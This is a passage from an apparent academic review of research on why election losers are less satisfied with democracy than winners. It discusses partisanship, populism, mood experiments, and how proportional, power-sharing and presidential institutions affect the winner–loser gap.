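Committed supporters seem to take defeat harder. Huddy and colleagues (2015) found that strong partisans in the United States felt angrier than weak ones at the prospect of losing an election. Lawall, Michalaki and Tsakiris (2026), in *Angry losers?*, cite research in which people who cared a lot about their party were less satisfied with democracy when they imagined the party losing.

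There is evidence that people who feel warmly about a party are more satisfied with democracy in general, especially where the party system is well established. A devoted supporter of a losing party may therefore mind the defeat more than a lukewarm one and still be more satisfied with democracy.

Defeat can also weaken attachment to one's own party. Phillips and Warner (2026), in *Election Outcomes and Affective Polarization in the United States*, studied how Americans' feelings about the parties changed after their side won or lost the White House, and after hundreds of close races below the national level. In both cases, a gap in affective polarization opened between winners and losers after the vote, mainly because losers cooled toward their own party. Losers may direct at their party some of the frustration that, on the emotional account, they would direct at the system.

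### Dislike of the winner

Most studies combine attachment and dislike in a single measure of affective polarization. Tomic and colleagues calculate it as the average gap between the ratings of a person's favorite party and the others, with larger parties counting for more. In a two-party system with ratings from 0 to 10, a voter who gives her own party 10 and the rival 5 has a score of 5. So does a voter who gives his own party 5 and the rival 0, although she is devoted to her party and indifferent to the rival, while he is lukewarm about his party and detests the rival.

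If the gap is larger among affectively polarized people, either attachment to their own party or dislike of opponents could be responsible. The same is true of the 35 elections that Tomic and colleagues studied and of Lisa Janssen's research on Britain, which Janssen describes on The Loop. Janssen used panel surveys from the general elections of 2015 and 2019, both of which gave the Conservatives a majority of seats. After the 2015 election, Conservative voters became more satisfied with democracy and other voters became less satisfied. Both changes were larger among polarized people, and the effects were much stronger in 2019.

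The pattern was the same for perceived ideological polarization, which is how far apart people think the parties' positions are. Someone who sees the parties as far apart has more to fear from the winner's policies, however they feel about its supporters. The British results therefore fit an explanation based on policy about as well as one based on emotion. Brexit dominated the 2019 election, so higher stakes could explain why polarized losers reacted more strongly that year.

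In *Enemy Mine*, Ridge (2020) separated dislike from attachment by studying negative partisanship, or hostility to a particular party. She measured it by whether people disliked a party and by whether they would never vote for it. Negative partisans were less satisfied with democracy, particularly if they were hostile to a major party, and the gap between winners and losers was larger among them. Defeat mattered most to people hostile to a party in government. But dissatisfaction may come before the hostility, since people fed up with politics have reason to dislike the major parties that run it.

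The survey of invented German election results avoids this problem because a computer generated the outcomes at random, so people's earlier dissatisfaction cannot explain why they rated one outcome below another. Blais and colleagues expected the success of people's favorite party to matter more than that of the party they most disliked, but found the reverse. Among Greens supporters, 84 percent disliked the AfD most, and 69 percent of AfD supporters disliked the Greens most. The table shows how each group reacted, on scales from 0 to 10, when its main opponent was in the invented government.

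| | Acceptance, opponent out of government | Acceptance, opponent in government | Likelihood of protest, opponent out | Likelihood of protest, opponent in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens supporters (opponent: AfD) | 5.52 | 2.46 | 1.39 | 4.95 |
| AfD supporters (opponent: Greens) | 5.02 | 4.42 | 2.09 | 2.63 |

Greens supporters may partly have been reacting to their own party's absence, because a coalition that included the AfD needed the Greens less often. If general hostility between the two camps explained the results, AfD supporters should have reacted about as strongly. Many Greens supporters may see the AfD as a danger to democracy. Blais and colleagues did not ask people for their reasons, and they acknowledge that some people may reject an outcome to defend democracy.

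In *Assessing the Severity and Nature of Losers' Consent Erosion in Polarized Societies*, Canalejo-Molero and Le Corre Juratic first compared several elections using a regression discontinuity design. They found that a victory by a disliked party lowers satisfaction with democracy among voters of all kinds, not only supporters of radical parties or the main opposition. Then, before Austria's 2024 election, they showed people descriptions of possible results. People were more supportive of undemocratic behavior when the described winner was the party they disliked most, and the main reason they gave was concern that the winner would break democratic norms.

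Fear of what a government will do is different from hurt pride. In Przeworski's model, losers comply because they expect a fair chance at the next election. People who expect the winner to dismantle the rules have reason to doubt that they will get one. If their fear is unfounded, the winner can ease it by governing within the law, but that would do little for people who are simply angry about losing.

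The effect of a disliked party's victory also contrasts with results from Norway, the Netherlands and Iceland, where Daoust, Nemčok and colleagues found no drop in satisfaction after losers learned who would govern. Mainstream parties formed all three governments, so losers may care more about who governs than about their own party being out of office.

### Populist voters

Populists have a particular reason to blame the system for a defeat. Schäfer and Wenker (2025), in *Losers' Dissent*, describe populism as a worldview that sets ordinary people against a corrupt elite, treats politics as a struggle between friends and enemies, and denies that disagreement is legitimate. Someone who believes that the people share a single will, and that one party speaks for it, can hardly believe that the people voted for another party, and so takes defeat as evidence that democracy is not working. This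 resembles face-saving, but the conclusion follows from what the voter believed before the election.

Schäfer and Wenker analysed post-election surveys from 39 countries that asked seven questions about populist attitudes. Losing lowered satisfaction with democracy nearly three times as much among the most populist respondents as among the least populist. They found a similar pattern in 200 elections in 57 countries between 1996 and 2019, using experts' ratings of how populist each voter's party was. These ratings are a crude substitute for voters' own attitudes, since the two measures correlate at only 0.33.

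Panel surveys, which question the same people more than once, give stronger evidence. Schäfer and Wenker used German panels from the August before the 2017 and 2021 elections and from just after each new government formed. They compared winners and losers who had been equally satisfied with democracy beforehand. Losing made no difference to satisfaction among the least populist voters, but the most populist losers were about 12 points less satisfied than equally populist winners on a scale from 0 to 100.

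The German result was no longer statistically significant when Schäfer and Wenker left out AfD voters. The researchers had expected this, since the AfD is by far the country's most populist party and attracts the most populist voters. But the other parties also refuse to govern with the AfD. Its voters may be dissatisfied because they think the system is rigged or because they see no prospect of their party taking office, and this analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations.

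The Dutch panel covered the elections of 2010, 2012 and 2017. Losing again had a larger effect the more populist a voter's party was. Voters for non-populist parties were about equally satisfied whether they won or lost. The small average difference that Erhardt found between Dutch winners and losers may therefore combine a large effect on a few voters with almost none on the rest.

Populist voters should also regain confidence when their party takes power, and some evidence suggests they do. Schäfer and Wenker cite research showing that after Norway's populist Progress Party joined the government in 2013, satisfaction declined more slowly among its supporters than among other voters. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro's victory narrowed the gap between winners and losers in support for the political system but widened the gap in tolerance of antidemocratic behavior. A populist victory can therefore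 narrow the satisfaction gap while weakening winners' restraint. Schäfer and Wenker knew of no panel study that could show how voters react when a populist party that has led a government loses power.

Populists may not have stronger feelings about elections than other people. In *Polarization but Not Populism Strengthens the Association Between Presidential Election Results and Emotions*, Kim, Muraoka and colleagues analyzed more than 15 million reactions to posts on parties' Facebook pages around 29 presidential elections in 26 democracies. Where the parties were ideologically far apart, the shares of "Love" and "Angry" reactions changed markedly after the vote. The presence of a populist party made no clear difference. These reactions come from people who follow a party's page, and they show feelings about the result, not opinions of democracy.

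### Changing people's moods

Winning an election gives voters both a good mood and the prospect of policies they like. To study mood alone, Singh, Fournier and Roy (2026) looked for events that people care about but have no political consequences. The University of Georgia's *Winning feels good. Does it change how we feel about democracy?* describes their three tests.

Singh, Fournier and Roy surveyed people in the Los Angeles and Cincinnati regions before and after the 2022 Super Bowl, the American football championship game, which the two regions' teams played. Fans of the winning team were in a better mood afterward and fans of the losing team were not, but satisfaction with democracy did not change meaningfully in either group. The results were similar for the 2022 soccer World Cup final between Argentina and France. The researchers also showed people either a cheerful or a sad scene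 from *The Lion King*, which changed viewers' moods as intended but not their satisfaction with democracy.

Together, these tests are good evidence that passing moods do not produce the gap. The university's summary also concludes that support for democracy depends on governments delivering the policies they promised, but none of the tests varied policy or involved anger at a political opponent. A voter may blame the political system for putting a hated party in power, whereas a football fan has no reason to blame it for a lost game.

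Lawall and colleagues came closer to that situation by reminding Americans of elections their party had really lost. The first experiment, after the 2022 midterms, had 705 participants. Democrats read about losing the House of Representatives and Republicans about not winning the Senate. The second, after the 2024 presidential election, had 1,077 participants, all Democrats. Participants read a news report of the defeat along with angry or worried comments from other voters, then wrote about their own feelings. The comparison group read and wrote about stadium licensing in the first experiment, and read the same election news without the comments in the second.

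Reading the angry comments made Democrats angrier about the election result in both years. In 2022, 24 percent of those who read them felt very or extremely angry, compared with 14 percent of the comparison group. In 2024, the figures were 54 percent and 44 percent. The worried comments increased worry only in 2022, probably because about 70 percent of Democrats were already intensely worried after the 2024 election.

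Lawall and colleagues then asked participants questions such as when, if ever, it is acceptable to threaten the other party's leaders, and whether their own party should draw electoral districts to its advantage. They predicted that the reminders would increase support for violence and reduce support for democratic norms, but neither happened in either experiment, even among people with strong feelings about the parties.

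This is reassuring, but the experiments were not very sensitive. Lawall and colleagues chose their sample sizes to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and the angry comments made only about 10 more people in every 100 intensely angry. If the comments affected only those 10, their support for violence would have had to rise by about two standard deviations, a very large change, to produce an average effect of that size. The comments probably also made some people a little angrier without making them intensely angry, but the experiments could still have missed a moderate effect of anger.

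The comparison group in 2024 had also lost the election and was already angry. The experiment therefore compared losers who differed only slightly in anger, and could not show how losing itself had affected them. Lawall and colleagues did not ask about satisfaction with democracy, so their results are more relevant to losers' commitment to democratic norms than to the gap in satisfaction.

Researchers can study hostility more directly by increasing it. Lawall and colleagues cite Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2022), who raised affective polarization in experiments and found no drop in support for democratic norms. But hostility created during a survey may have different effects from hostility that has built up over years and that news about the winner can keep renewing throughout a government's term. None of the experiments rules out lasting hostility as a cause of the gap.

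### Whether losing makes people unhappy

If voters experience their party's defeat as their own, losing should also affect how they feel about their lives. Toshkov and Mazepus compared winners with other citizens among about 92,000 respondents to the 2012 and 2018 rounds of the European Social Survey. Winners were happier and more satisfied with their lives, by 0.08 standard deviations in older democracies and about twice that in newer ones. The difference was larger among people who felt close to a party, as the emotional account predicts.

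These differences are small. In New Zealand, National voters' satisfaction with democracy fell by about three times as much when their party unexpectedly lost office. If losers were transferring a general unhappiness to the political system, one would expect it to be at least as easy to detect in their own lives as in their opinion of democracy. Happier people may also be more likely to vote for the parties that usually govern.

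Toshkov and Mazepus checked this using the same Dutch panel and the same three elections as Schäfer and Wenker. On most measures, including happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression, voters whose party entered or left government did not change significantly compared with everyone else. Voters whose party entered government reported slightly better health and felt more connected to other people, but these results were not very robust. The panel may have missed some effects because people in poor health were more likely to drop out, and because some questions covered only the previous month, which began after the election.

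*Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (Stavrova and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on well-being as mixed. Studies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom found no significant changes among winners or losers. The evidence for an emotional effect is stronger in the United States, where the parties are polarized and one office matters a great deal. Toshkov and Mazepus cite a study that found adults in states won by Hillary Clinton had 54.6 million more days of poor mental health in December 2016 than in October. The comparison is crude because it includes Donald Trump's voters in those states, and people's mental health may vary with the season.

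## Proportional and power-sharing institutions

Americans seem to take defeat harder than Dutch voters, perhaps because the winner of an American election gets more power. If so, a country could make defeat easier to accept by changing its institutions. Researchers have tested this idea since the 1990s, and their results depend heavily on which countries and institutions they compare.

### From seats to satisfaction

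In *Patterns of Democracy* (2012, first published in 1999), Lijphart compares 36 democracies on ten institutional features and finds that the features fall into two groups. The executives–parties dimension covers the number of parties, whether one party or several hold the cabinet, the balance of power between cabinet and parliament, how proportional the electoral rules are, and whether interest groups compete for influence or coordinate with the government. The federal–unitary dimension covers federalism, the second chamber, constitutional amendment, judicial review and the central bank. A country can be majoritarian on one dimension and consensual on the other, as Canada is. Almost all research on the winner–loser gap concerns the executives–parties dimension.

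One argument for consensual institutions is that they help losers by giving their parties seats in proportion to their votes. In *Consensualism, Democratic Satisfaction, Political Trust and the Winner-Loser Gap*, a review of two decades of research, Van der Meer and Kern (2019) compare two parties with similar support. In 2015 the UK Independence Party won 12.6 percent of the British vote and one of 650 seats. In 2017 the Dutch Freedom Party won 13.1 percent of the vote and 13.3 percent of the seats. Neither party entered government, but the Dutch party's voters could at least hear their concerns in parliament.

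The losing parties' seats then have to bring influence. Where no party has a majority, parties have to bargain, and one outside the cabinet can trade its votes for concessions or hope to join the next coalition. This influence keeps policy closer to what losing voters want, which should make them more satisfied with the system.

This reasoning can fail in several ways. One party may win a majority even under proportional rules, which leaves the others with seats but no influence. Other parties may refuse to deal with a losing party, as they did with the Sweden Democrats. Losers may also have influence without noticing it.

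There is also good reason to expect the opposite. Under one-party government, voters know whom to blame and can remove the whole government at once. Coalition partners can blame each other, and a party that loses votes may return to office with new allies. Van der Meer and Kern treat this accountability as a second source of satisfaction, which favors majoritarian systems. Accountability could help losers too. In the example based on Przeworski's coin toss, losers complied even when the winner took 70 percent, provided they had an even chance next time.

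Lijphart claimed that people in consensual democracies were about 17 percentage points more satisfied with democracy than people in majoritarian ones. He also claimed that the gap between winners and losers was more than 16 points smaller in a typical consensual democracy than in a typical majoritarian one. He called this gap "a more sensitive measure of the breadth of satisfaction" than the overall level.

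### Eleven European democracies

Lijphart took the second figure from Anderson and Guillory's *Political Institutions and Satisfaction with Democracy* (1997). They combined Eurobarometer surveys from eleven European democracies with each country's score on Lijphart's index, which runs from majoritarian to consensual. They sorted respondents by whether they belonged to the political majority or the minority.

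Losers were less satisfied with democracy than winners overall, but the gap was smaller in countries with more consensual institutions. Losers were more satisfied in those countries than in more majoritarian ones, and winners were less satisfied. This is what one would expect if both groups respond to how much the winner of an election gets.

The finding became the starting point for later research, but it came from eleven countries observed at about the same time, so one or two unusual countries could have produced much of the pattern. Anderson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2005 book, using a 1999 survey of the 15 members of the European Union. They divided the countries into four groups by electoral system and found that losing lowered satisfaction less where the rules were more proportional.

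### Whether losers rise or winners fall

Later studies usually test the idea with a single equation for everyone. It adds institutions to the equation that separated winning from policy distance:

satisfaction = a + wW + cC + m(W × C)

W is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and C is the country's score for consensual institutions. The last term, an interaction, lets the effect of winning depend on the institutions. For losers W is zero, so their satisfaction is a + cC, and c is what they gain from each additional point of consensualism. Winners gain c + m from the same point. The gap between the two is

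gap = w + mC

If m is negative, the gap shrinks as institutions become more consensual, but m alone doesn't show which group's satisfaction changed. The table gives three invented cases in which a country moves from C = 0 to C = 1. In each case, losers' satisfaction starts at 5.0 and winners' at 6.0 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each group makes up half the voters.

| | c | m | Losers after | Winners after | Gap after | Average after |
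|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losers rise | 0.5 | −0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.75 |
| Winners fall | 0 | −0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5.25 |
| Both change | 0.25 | −0.5 | 5.25 | 5.75 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The gap halves in all three cases (m = −0.5), but average satisfaction rises from 5.5 to 5.75 in the first, falls to 5.25 in the second and stays at 5.5 in the third. Someone who cares about losers' consent would welcome the first case but be indifferent to the second, because losers are no more satisfied. Anderson and Guillory's result resembles the third case.

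### Thirty European countries

*Political support among winners and losers* (Martini and Quaranta 2019) is the largest European test, using 162 national samples from the European Social Survey, taken in 30 countries between 2002 and 2015. Its index of consensual institutions combines the number of parties in parliament, the number in the cabinet, the proportionality of election results, the balance between government and parliament, and how far policymakers consult organizations such as unions.

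After adjustment for other differences, losers were 0.70 points less satisfied with democracy than winners on the 0-to-10 scale. The gap ranged from 0.22 to 1.28 points across countries. The Netherlands, Switzerland, Finland and Belgium had some of the narrowest gaps, and Cyprus, Hungary, Croatia, France and Spain had the widest. Spain has proportional rules, but one party governed alone there throughout these years, so such rules do not always lead to shared government.

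Each additional point on the index was associated with a gap 0.168 points smaller, about a quarter of the average gap. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.017 to 0.321, so the true figure could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. The result for trust in parliament was similar, at 0.158.

Martini and Quaranta conclude that the gap is smaller in consensual countries because losers are more satisfied there, by about one point between the two ends of the index, while winners are about equally satisfied everywhere. This is the first case in the table and differs from what Anderson and Guillory found. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the gap shrinks. The estimate for winners is 0.025 per point of the index, with an interval from −0.232 to 0.278, so their satisfaction could fall by as much as losers' appears to rise. Comparing winners and losers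 within a country removes the effect of whatever makes the whole country contented or discontented, but comparing winners across countries does not.

They also tested whether the gap shrinks when a country's own institutions become more consensual. They split each country's index into its average over the whole period, which shows how countries differ, and its distance from that average in each survey, which shows how the country changed. If a country scored 0.2 in one survey and 0.6 in another, its average would be 0.4 and its distances −0.2 and 0.2.

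Institutional changes within countries had no significant effect on the gap. Martini and Quaranta suggest that voters need time to get used to new arrangements. The data are also weak because institutions changed little in 13 years. The estimate for change over time is 0.055, with an interval from −0.084 to 0.194. The interval includes both zero and the 0.168 found between countries, so a reform could have no effect or one as large as the difference between countries.

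### Africa, Asia and Latin America

Most evidence for Lijphart's argument comes from Western Europe. In *A global analysis of how losing an election affects voter satisfaction*, Farrer and Zingher (2018) tested it on regional surveys from four continents that ask nearly the same question on a scale from 1 to 4. They classified countries by electoral rules alone, as a stand-in for consensual institutions in general. The table shows how much less satisfied losers were than winners.

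| Region | Countries | Gap under majoritarian rules | Gap under proportional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 12 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Asia | 8 | 0.18 (mixed rules) | about zero |
| Africa | 13 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Latin America | 17 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The Asian sample had no purely majoritarian countries, so proportional systems there are compared with systems that mix majoritarian and proportional rules. All four differences are statistically significant. For Europe, the gaps calculated from Farrer and Zingher's regression table (0.31 and 0.16) are larger than those given in their text, but both sources show a gap roughly half as large under proportional rules.

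In Africa and Latin America the gap was wider under proportional rules. Farrer and Zingher attribute the difference between continents to uncertainty. Where parties are new or change their programs once in office, voters cannot easily tell what a vote for a small party will lead to. Pooling all four continents, they found that losers were more satisfied under proportional rules only in countries that had been stable democracies for about 40 years.

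Another possible explanation is that seats bring little influence in many of these countries. South Africa and Namibia had proportional rules, but a single party won a majority at every election in the years the African surveys cover. Many Latin American countries elect their legislatures proportionally but give much of the power to a directly elected president, an office that parties cannot divide. Lijphart's argument would not predict a smaller gap in either case. Farrer and Zingher's single measure of electoral rules cannot distinguish these countries from those where proportional rules lead to shared government.

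The European result also has a narrow basis, despite the 38,567 respondents. Only 17 percent of them lived under majoritarian rules, about the share that two of the twelve countries would supply, so the halving of the gap reflects a contrast between about two countries and the rest.

The gap tends to be smaller in European democracies with more consensual institutions, but the opposite pattern on two other continents is strong evidence that proportional electoral rules alone do not shrink it.

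### Proportional seats and divided governments

Lijphart's executives–parties dimension combines several institutions because they tend to occur together, but a reformer has to choose among them, and they may have different effects. Christmann and Torcal argue in *The Effects of Government System Fractionalization on Satisfaction with Democracy* that two of the most important have opposite effects on satisfaction.

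One is how faithfully an election turns votes into seats. They measured it with the Gallagher index, which uses the difference between each party's percentage of the votes, v, and its percentage of the seats, s:

G = √(½ Σ(v − s)²)

If three parties win 45, 35 and 20 percent of the votes and 60, 35 and 5 percent of the seats, the differences are 15, 0 and −15. Half the sum of their squares is 225, and G is the square root of that, 15. If the seat shares were 46, 35 and 19 percent, G would be 1.

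The other is how many parties the government contains and how evenly they divide its seats. Government fractionalization measures this as the chance that two randomly chosen deputies from the governing parties belong to different parties. It is zero for a one-party government and about 0.6 for the invented coalition of Social Democrats, Liberals and Conservatives, with 40, 20 and 60 seats.

Christmann and Torcal collected surveys of about a million respondents in 58 democracies between 1990 and 2012, covering 300 elections. On average, about half the people in a country were satisfied with democracy. Satisfaction was lower in countries with more disproportional results, an effect about as strong as that of economic growth. It was also lower in countries with more divided governments, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in fractionalization. The number of parties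 competing in elections had a similar effect, of about 4 points.

Proportional rules usually produce both fairer results and more parties in government, and their effects on satisfaction partly cancel out. A study that combines the two in one index, or compares proportional with majoritarian systems, may therefore find no effect. Christmann and Torcal think citizens are happiest with what Carey and Hix (2011) called the electoral "sweet spot", a proportional system with few seats per district, which represents voters fairly without letting many small parties into parliament.

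The study then examined 84,000 voters from 96 elections in 38 countries. People were less satisfied if their party had a smaller share of the seats than of the votes, which confirms the result from the 13 election studies in Canada and Europe. This effect was stronger under more divided governments. Voters for the party that led the government gained more than twice as much satisfaction as voters for its junior partners.

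The more divided the government, the less satisfaction voters gained from supporting its leading party, while the gain for junior partners' voters did not change. This fits Anderson and Guillory's finding that winners are less satisfied under power-sharing, and shows that the reduction was among the largest governing party's voters. Coalition government can therefore narrow the gap by reducing winners' satisfaction.

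Where broad coalitions govern, more of the winners voted for junior partners, and these voters gain less from winning in any country. The average gap will therefore be smaller under broad coalitions even if institutions do not change how any particular kind of voter reacts. Studies that divide voters only into winners and losers, as Martini and Quaranta's does, cannot separate the effect of institutions on voters' reactions from this difference in the mix of winners.

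Bernauer and Vatter (2012), in *Can't get no satisfaction with the Westminster model?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the parts of power-sharing. According to van der Meer and Kern, they split the executives–parties dimension in two. The part covering direct democracy and oversized coalitions, which include more parties than they need for a majority, was associated with higher satisfaction, but the part covering the remaining features, including proportional election results, was not.

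The two studies are hard to reconcile because oversized coalitions divide a government among several parties, which should lower satisfaction if Christmann and Torcal are right. Switzerland combines oversized coalitions with frequent referendums more than any other country, so Bernauer and Vatter's result may depend heavily on high satisfaction there. Sanders and colleagues (2014) found no effect of Lijphart's dimensions as a whole, but they found higher satisfaction where election results were more proportional and where it was clearer who was responsible for government decisions, which supports Christmann and Torcal.

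Van der Meer and Kern also summarize a 2006 study in which Magalhães found more confidence in political institutions where parties got fair shares of seats and shared power in parliament. He warned that power-sharing can turn into collusion. If the same parties govern together regardless of election results, voters can no longer hold them to account.

The evidence that people dislike their own party getting a smaller share of seats than of votes is fairly strong, since it comes from both panel surveys and comparisons between countries. The evidence that coalitions benefit losers is weaker. Christmann and Torcal suggest that people dislike coalitions because they blur responsibility, but acknowledge that the reason might be unstable or ineffective government. Their study did not test these explanations against each other.

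### Presidents, parliaments and federal states

Losers can have influence without a place in the cabinet if the legislature can check the government. In Latin America, where the powers of presidents and legislatures vary widely, Wang (2021) found that the gap in satisfaction between winners and losers was smaller where the legislature could oversee the president more effectively.

Martínez Rosón, Corral and Mateos (2025), in *Institutional Context and Satisfaction with Democracy*, asked whether the same holds for the politicians themselves. They analyzed 2,448 interviews with legislators in 17 Latin American countries between 2009 and 2022, and counted as winners those who considered themselves part of the government. Being a winner was the strongest predictor of satisfaction. They then examined four features that affect how much a legislator can do:

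- the president's power over legislation
- the legislature's own power to make policy
- whether legislators think they control the agenda
- the number of parties in the legislature

Legislators were less satisfied with democracy where the president had strong powers over legislation, mainly among the opposition. They were also less satisfied in chambers with many parties, mainly among government supporters. Those who thought legislators set the agenda were more satisfied. The formal powers of the legislature made no significant difference.

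A weaker president should narrow the gap by raising losers' satisfaction, while a more divided legislature should narrow it by lowering winners' satisfaction. A government facing a divided chamber has to bargain for every bill, which may frustrate its own legislators. Limiting the president's powers therefore looks like the more useful reform for voters who lost.

The study is limited as evidence about voters, because legislators feel the effects of these rules every working day and most citizens probably do not. It also compares only 17 countries. But research on the public has mostly found similar results. In addition to Wang's result, Martínez-Gallardo and Singer (2021) found that the stronger the president, the less satisfied supporters of the junior coalition parties were compared with the president's own supporters. Singh and Carlin (2015) found that Latin American citizens were most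 satisfied with democracy where presidents had moderate powers over legislation, and less satisfied where those powers were strong or weak.

Under federalism, a party that loses nationally may still govern a province, so its supporters can be winners at one level and losers at another. A second chamber can also give national losers a veto. In a lecture on Australia, Lijphart treated a second chamber as strong if it is as powerful as the first, has its own democratic mandate and differs in composition.

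There is little sign that federalism, decentralization or second chambers affect satisfaction with national democracy. Van der Meer and Kern cite three studies that found no significant effect of federalism or decentralization, and conflicting results on second chambers. However, most of this research concerns average satisfaction. Federalism should most help voters whose party governs their province but not the country, and a national average would hardly reflect changes in their satisfaction. The effect of federalism on the gap between winners and losers remains largely untested.

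### Average satisfaction

Lijphart's other claim was that people in consensual democracies are more satisfied on the whole. Van der Meer and Kern sorted the studies of this claim by result. Their lists include six that found consensual institutions raised satisfaction or political trust, seven that found this only for some measures, six that found no significant effect, and two that found the opposite.

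Norris (1999) used the World Values Survey, which covers many more countries than the Eurobarometer. Farrell and McAllister report in *Voter satisfaction and electoral systems* that her results were equivocal, but if anything people had more confidence in political institutions in majoritarian countries.

In *Satisfaction with democracy: Do institutions matter?*, Aarts and Thomassen (2008) found lower satisfaction in countries with proportional electoral systems. Satisfaction depended mainly on whether people felt represented, and less on whether they felt they could hold politicians to account. Proportional systems were associated with a stronger sense of accountability but not of representation, the reverse of what both sides in the theoretical debate assume. If voters don't perceive the advantages that political scientists attribute to each system, those advantages cannot easily explain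 their satisfaction.

Van der Meer and Kern found that the choice of region, attitude or statistical method did not explain the conflicting results, but the choice of survey made a difference. Studies using the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems tend to find that consensual institutions have no effect or a negative one. Its interviews take place around elections, when satisfaction is temporarily higher. If elections raise satisfaction more where they immediately decide who will govern, surveys taken at that time would make majoritarian systems look better than they would between elections.

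Consensual institutions can also raise average satisfaction by turning losers into winners, even if neither group becomes more satisfied. Suppose that losers average 5 and winners 6 under any government. Under one-party government, with 40 percent of voters on the winning side, the average is 5.4. Under a broad coalition with 60 percent, it is 5.6, although the gap is still one point. Studies of the gap miss this benefit because they measure losers' satisfaction but not the number of losers.

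Lijphart's claim about average satisfaction is therefore unproven. Fair seat shares probably raise satisfaction and divided governments may lower it, but the net effect varies with the countries surveyed and the timing of the surveys.

### Wealth, culture and polarization

Consensual democracies differ from majoritarian ones in more than their institutions. In Europe, many are small, rich countries with honest administrations. Wealth per person was the strongest single predictor of satisfaction in Christmann and Torcal's survey of individual voters. Wagner, Halla and Schneider (2008), in *The Quality of Institutions and Satisfaction with Democracy in Western Europe*, found that average satisfaction depended on the rule of law and low corruption. Van der Meer and Kern cite research, including Han and Chang (2016), linking changes in satisfaction within countries to economic performance.

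Donovan and Karp (2017), whose work Martínez Rosón and colleagues review, found that the positive effect of proportional systems disappeared after accounting for corruption and income inequality. They concluded that earlier research may have overestimated the effects of electoral rules.

Quaranta and Martini (2016) found no effect of proportional rules on satisfaction in Europe between 1973 and 2013, but their model included a separate term for each region, one of which covered the English-speaking countries. Van der Meer and Kern object that these terms remove too much of the variation in institutions. If most majoritarian systems belong to one group of countries, no statistical method can fully separate the effect of the rules from the effect of everything else those countries share.

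These problems affect the gap between winners and losers less than they affect average satisfaction. Wealth and honest government make both groups more satisfied, so their effects largely cancel out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. Martini and Quaranta found that better government and a stronger economy raised satisfaction in both groups without significantly changing the gap.

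A factor can bias research on the gap only if it affects winners and losers differently. Polarization, which is associated with a wider gap, is the most plausible candidate. If parties that get along are also more willing to share power, countries with power-sharing institutions would have smaller gaps even if those institutions had no effect. Martini and Quaranta adjusted for whether people felt close to a party, but not for how much they disliked other parties.

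The direction of influence is also unclear. Power-sharing might reduce hostility, because parties that may need each other's support after an election have a reason to be civil before it. *Power concentration and power diffusion*, a book chapter on the theory, quotes Bernauer and Vatter's point that power-sharing depends on the behavior of political leaders as well as on institutions. If a country's leaders refuse to cooperate, adopting Swiss rules might not make its politics work like Switzerland's.

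### Countries that changed their rules

The best way to separate the effects of institutions from those of culture would be to see whether losers become more satisfied when a country changes its institutions, but few democracies have made large changes. In Christmann and Torcal's data, 69 percent of the variation in satisfaction is between countries, and the proportionality of election results hardly changes within most countries. They found no effect of changes in proportionality or in the makeup of governments, but satisfaction fell when the number of parties competing in a country rose. In Israel, Belgium and Venezuela, the two changed almost in parallel. Voters might dislike fragmented politics, but discontented voters also create new parties, so the causation could run the other way.

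New Zealand is the most useful case. Until the mid-1990s it used plurality rule and was, like Britain, a standard example of a majoritarian democracy. In the 1993 election, the National Party won a bare majority of seats with 35 percent of the vote. In a referendum the same day, voters chose to adopt a proportional system similar to Germany's, which they first used in 1996.

Banducci, Donovan and Karp (1999) compared surveys from the 1993 and 1996 elections. Van der Meer and Kern report that voters thought the political system more responsive in 1996 than in 1993, but that trust in the government did not increase in the same way. This is consistent with the new rules making people feel better represented without making them think better of the people in power.

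Karp and Bowler (2001) studied satisfaction with democracy after the same reform. Martini and Quaranta report that they found an increase in losers' consent after the change to proportional representation, while Christmann and Torcal cite the article among those that associate majoritarian rules and concentrated governments with higher satisfaction. Both descriptions could be right if losers gained from the new electoral system while voters disliked the coalitions it produced. New Zealand's first coalition under the new rules took about two months to form and collapsed in less than two years.

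New Zealanders voted for reform partly because they were angry with both major parties after a decade of unpopular economic policies, and satisfaction that starts unusually low is likely to recover somewhat under any electoral rules. No comparable country kept the old system through the same events, so researchers cannot say how much of the improvement would have happened without the reform.

Lesotho, a far poorer country with a shorter experience of democracy, is a second case. In its 1998 election, the winning party took 79 of 80 seats with about 60 percent of the vote. Violent protests followed, and South Africa sent troops. Lesotho added proportional seats to its parliament before the next election, in 2002. Cho and Bratton (2006), whose study Farrer and Zingher cite, found that losers were less dissatisfied with democracy after the change.

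Lesotho differs from Farrer and Zingher's general finding for Africa, perhaps because the old rules had left the losers with almost no seats. The return of peace may also have raised satisfaction. But the two reforms are the closest thing to direct evidence that new rules can make losers more satisfied. Both gave seats to parties that the old rules had badly under-represented, and they offer much less support for the idea that coalition government helps losers.

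## The age and quality of a democracy

Proportional rules seem to help losers mainly in long-established democracies, as Farrer and Zingher found. But old democracies also tend to have independent courts and honest officials, and in most of them the main parties have taken turns in government. Any of these could make defeat easier to accept.

Przeworski's coin-toss model suggests why a democracy's age and quality might matter. Losers who have seen many elections have reason to expect another. Courts and a free press limit how much the winners can take from them before the next one. If governments have lost elections in the past, the present one probably can too.

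A country can have one of these features without the others. Botswana has been a democracy since independence in 1966 and is among the freest countries in Africa, but one party dominated its politics for 58 years before losing in October 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, *Gracious Losers Are a Win for Democracy*, 2025). In Nigeria, power changed hands in 1999 through a violent election whose result the opposition refused to accept. Moehler and Lindberg's *Narrowing the Legitimacy Gap* (2007) found almost no correlation (0.06) between how free and fair African elections were and whether power changed hands. *Democratization and electoral turnovers in sub-Saharan Africa and beyond* warns against treating every opposition victory as a step toward democracy.

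### Whether losers learn to lose

In their 2005 book, Anderson and colleagues compared 18 established democracies with 15 post-communist ones, using the European Values Study of 1999 and 2000. According to PRIO, losers were less supportive than winners on every measure, including belief in the core principles of democracy. Losing had a stronger effect in the newer democracies, and Anderson and colleagues concluded that voters there had not yet learned to lose.

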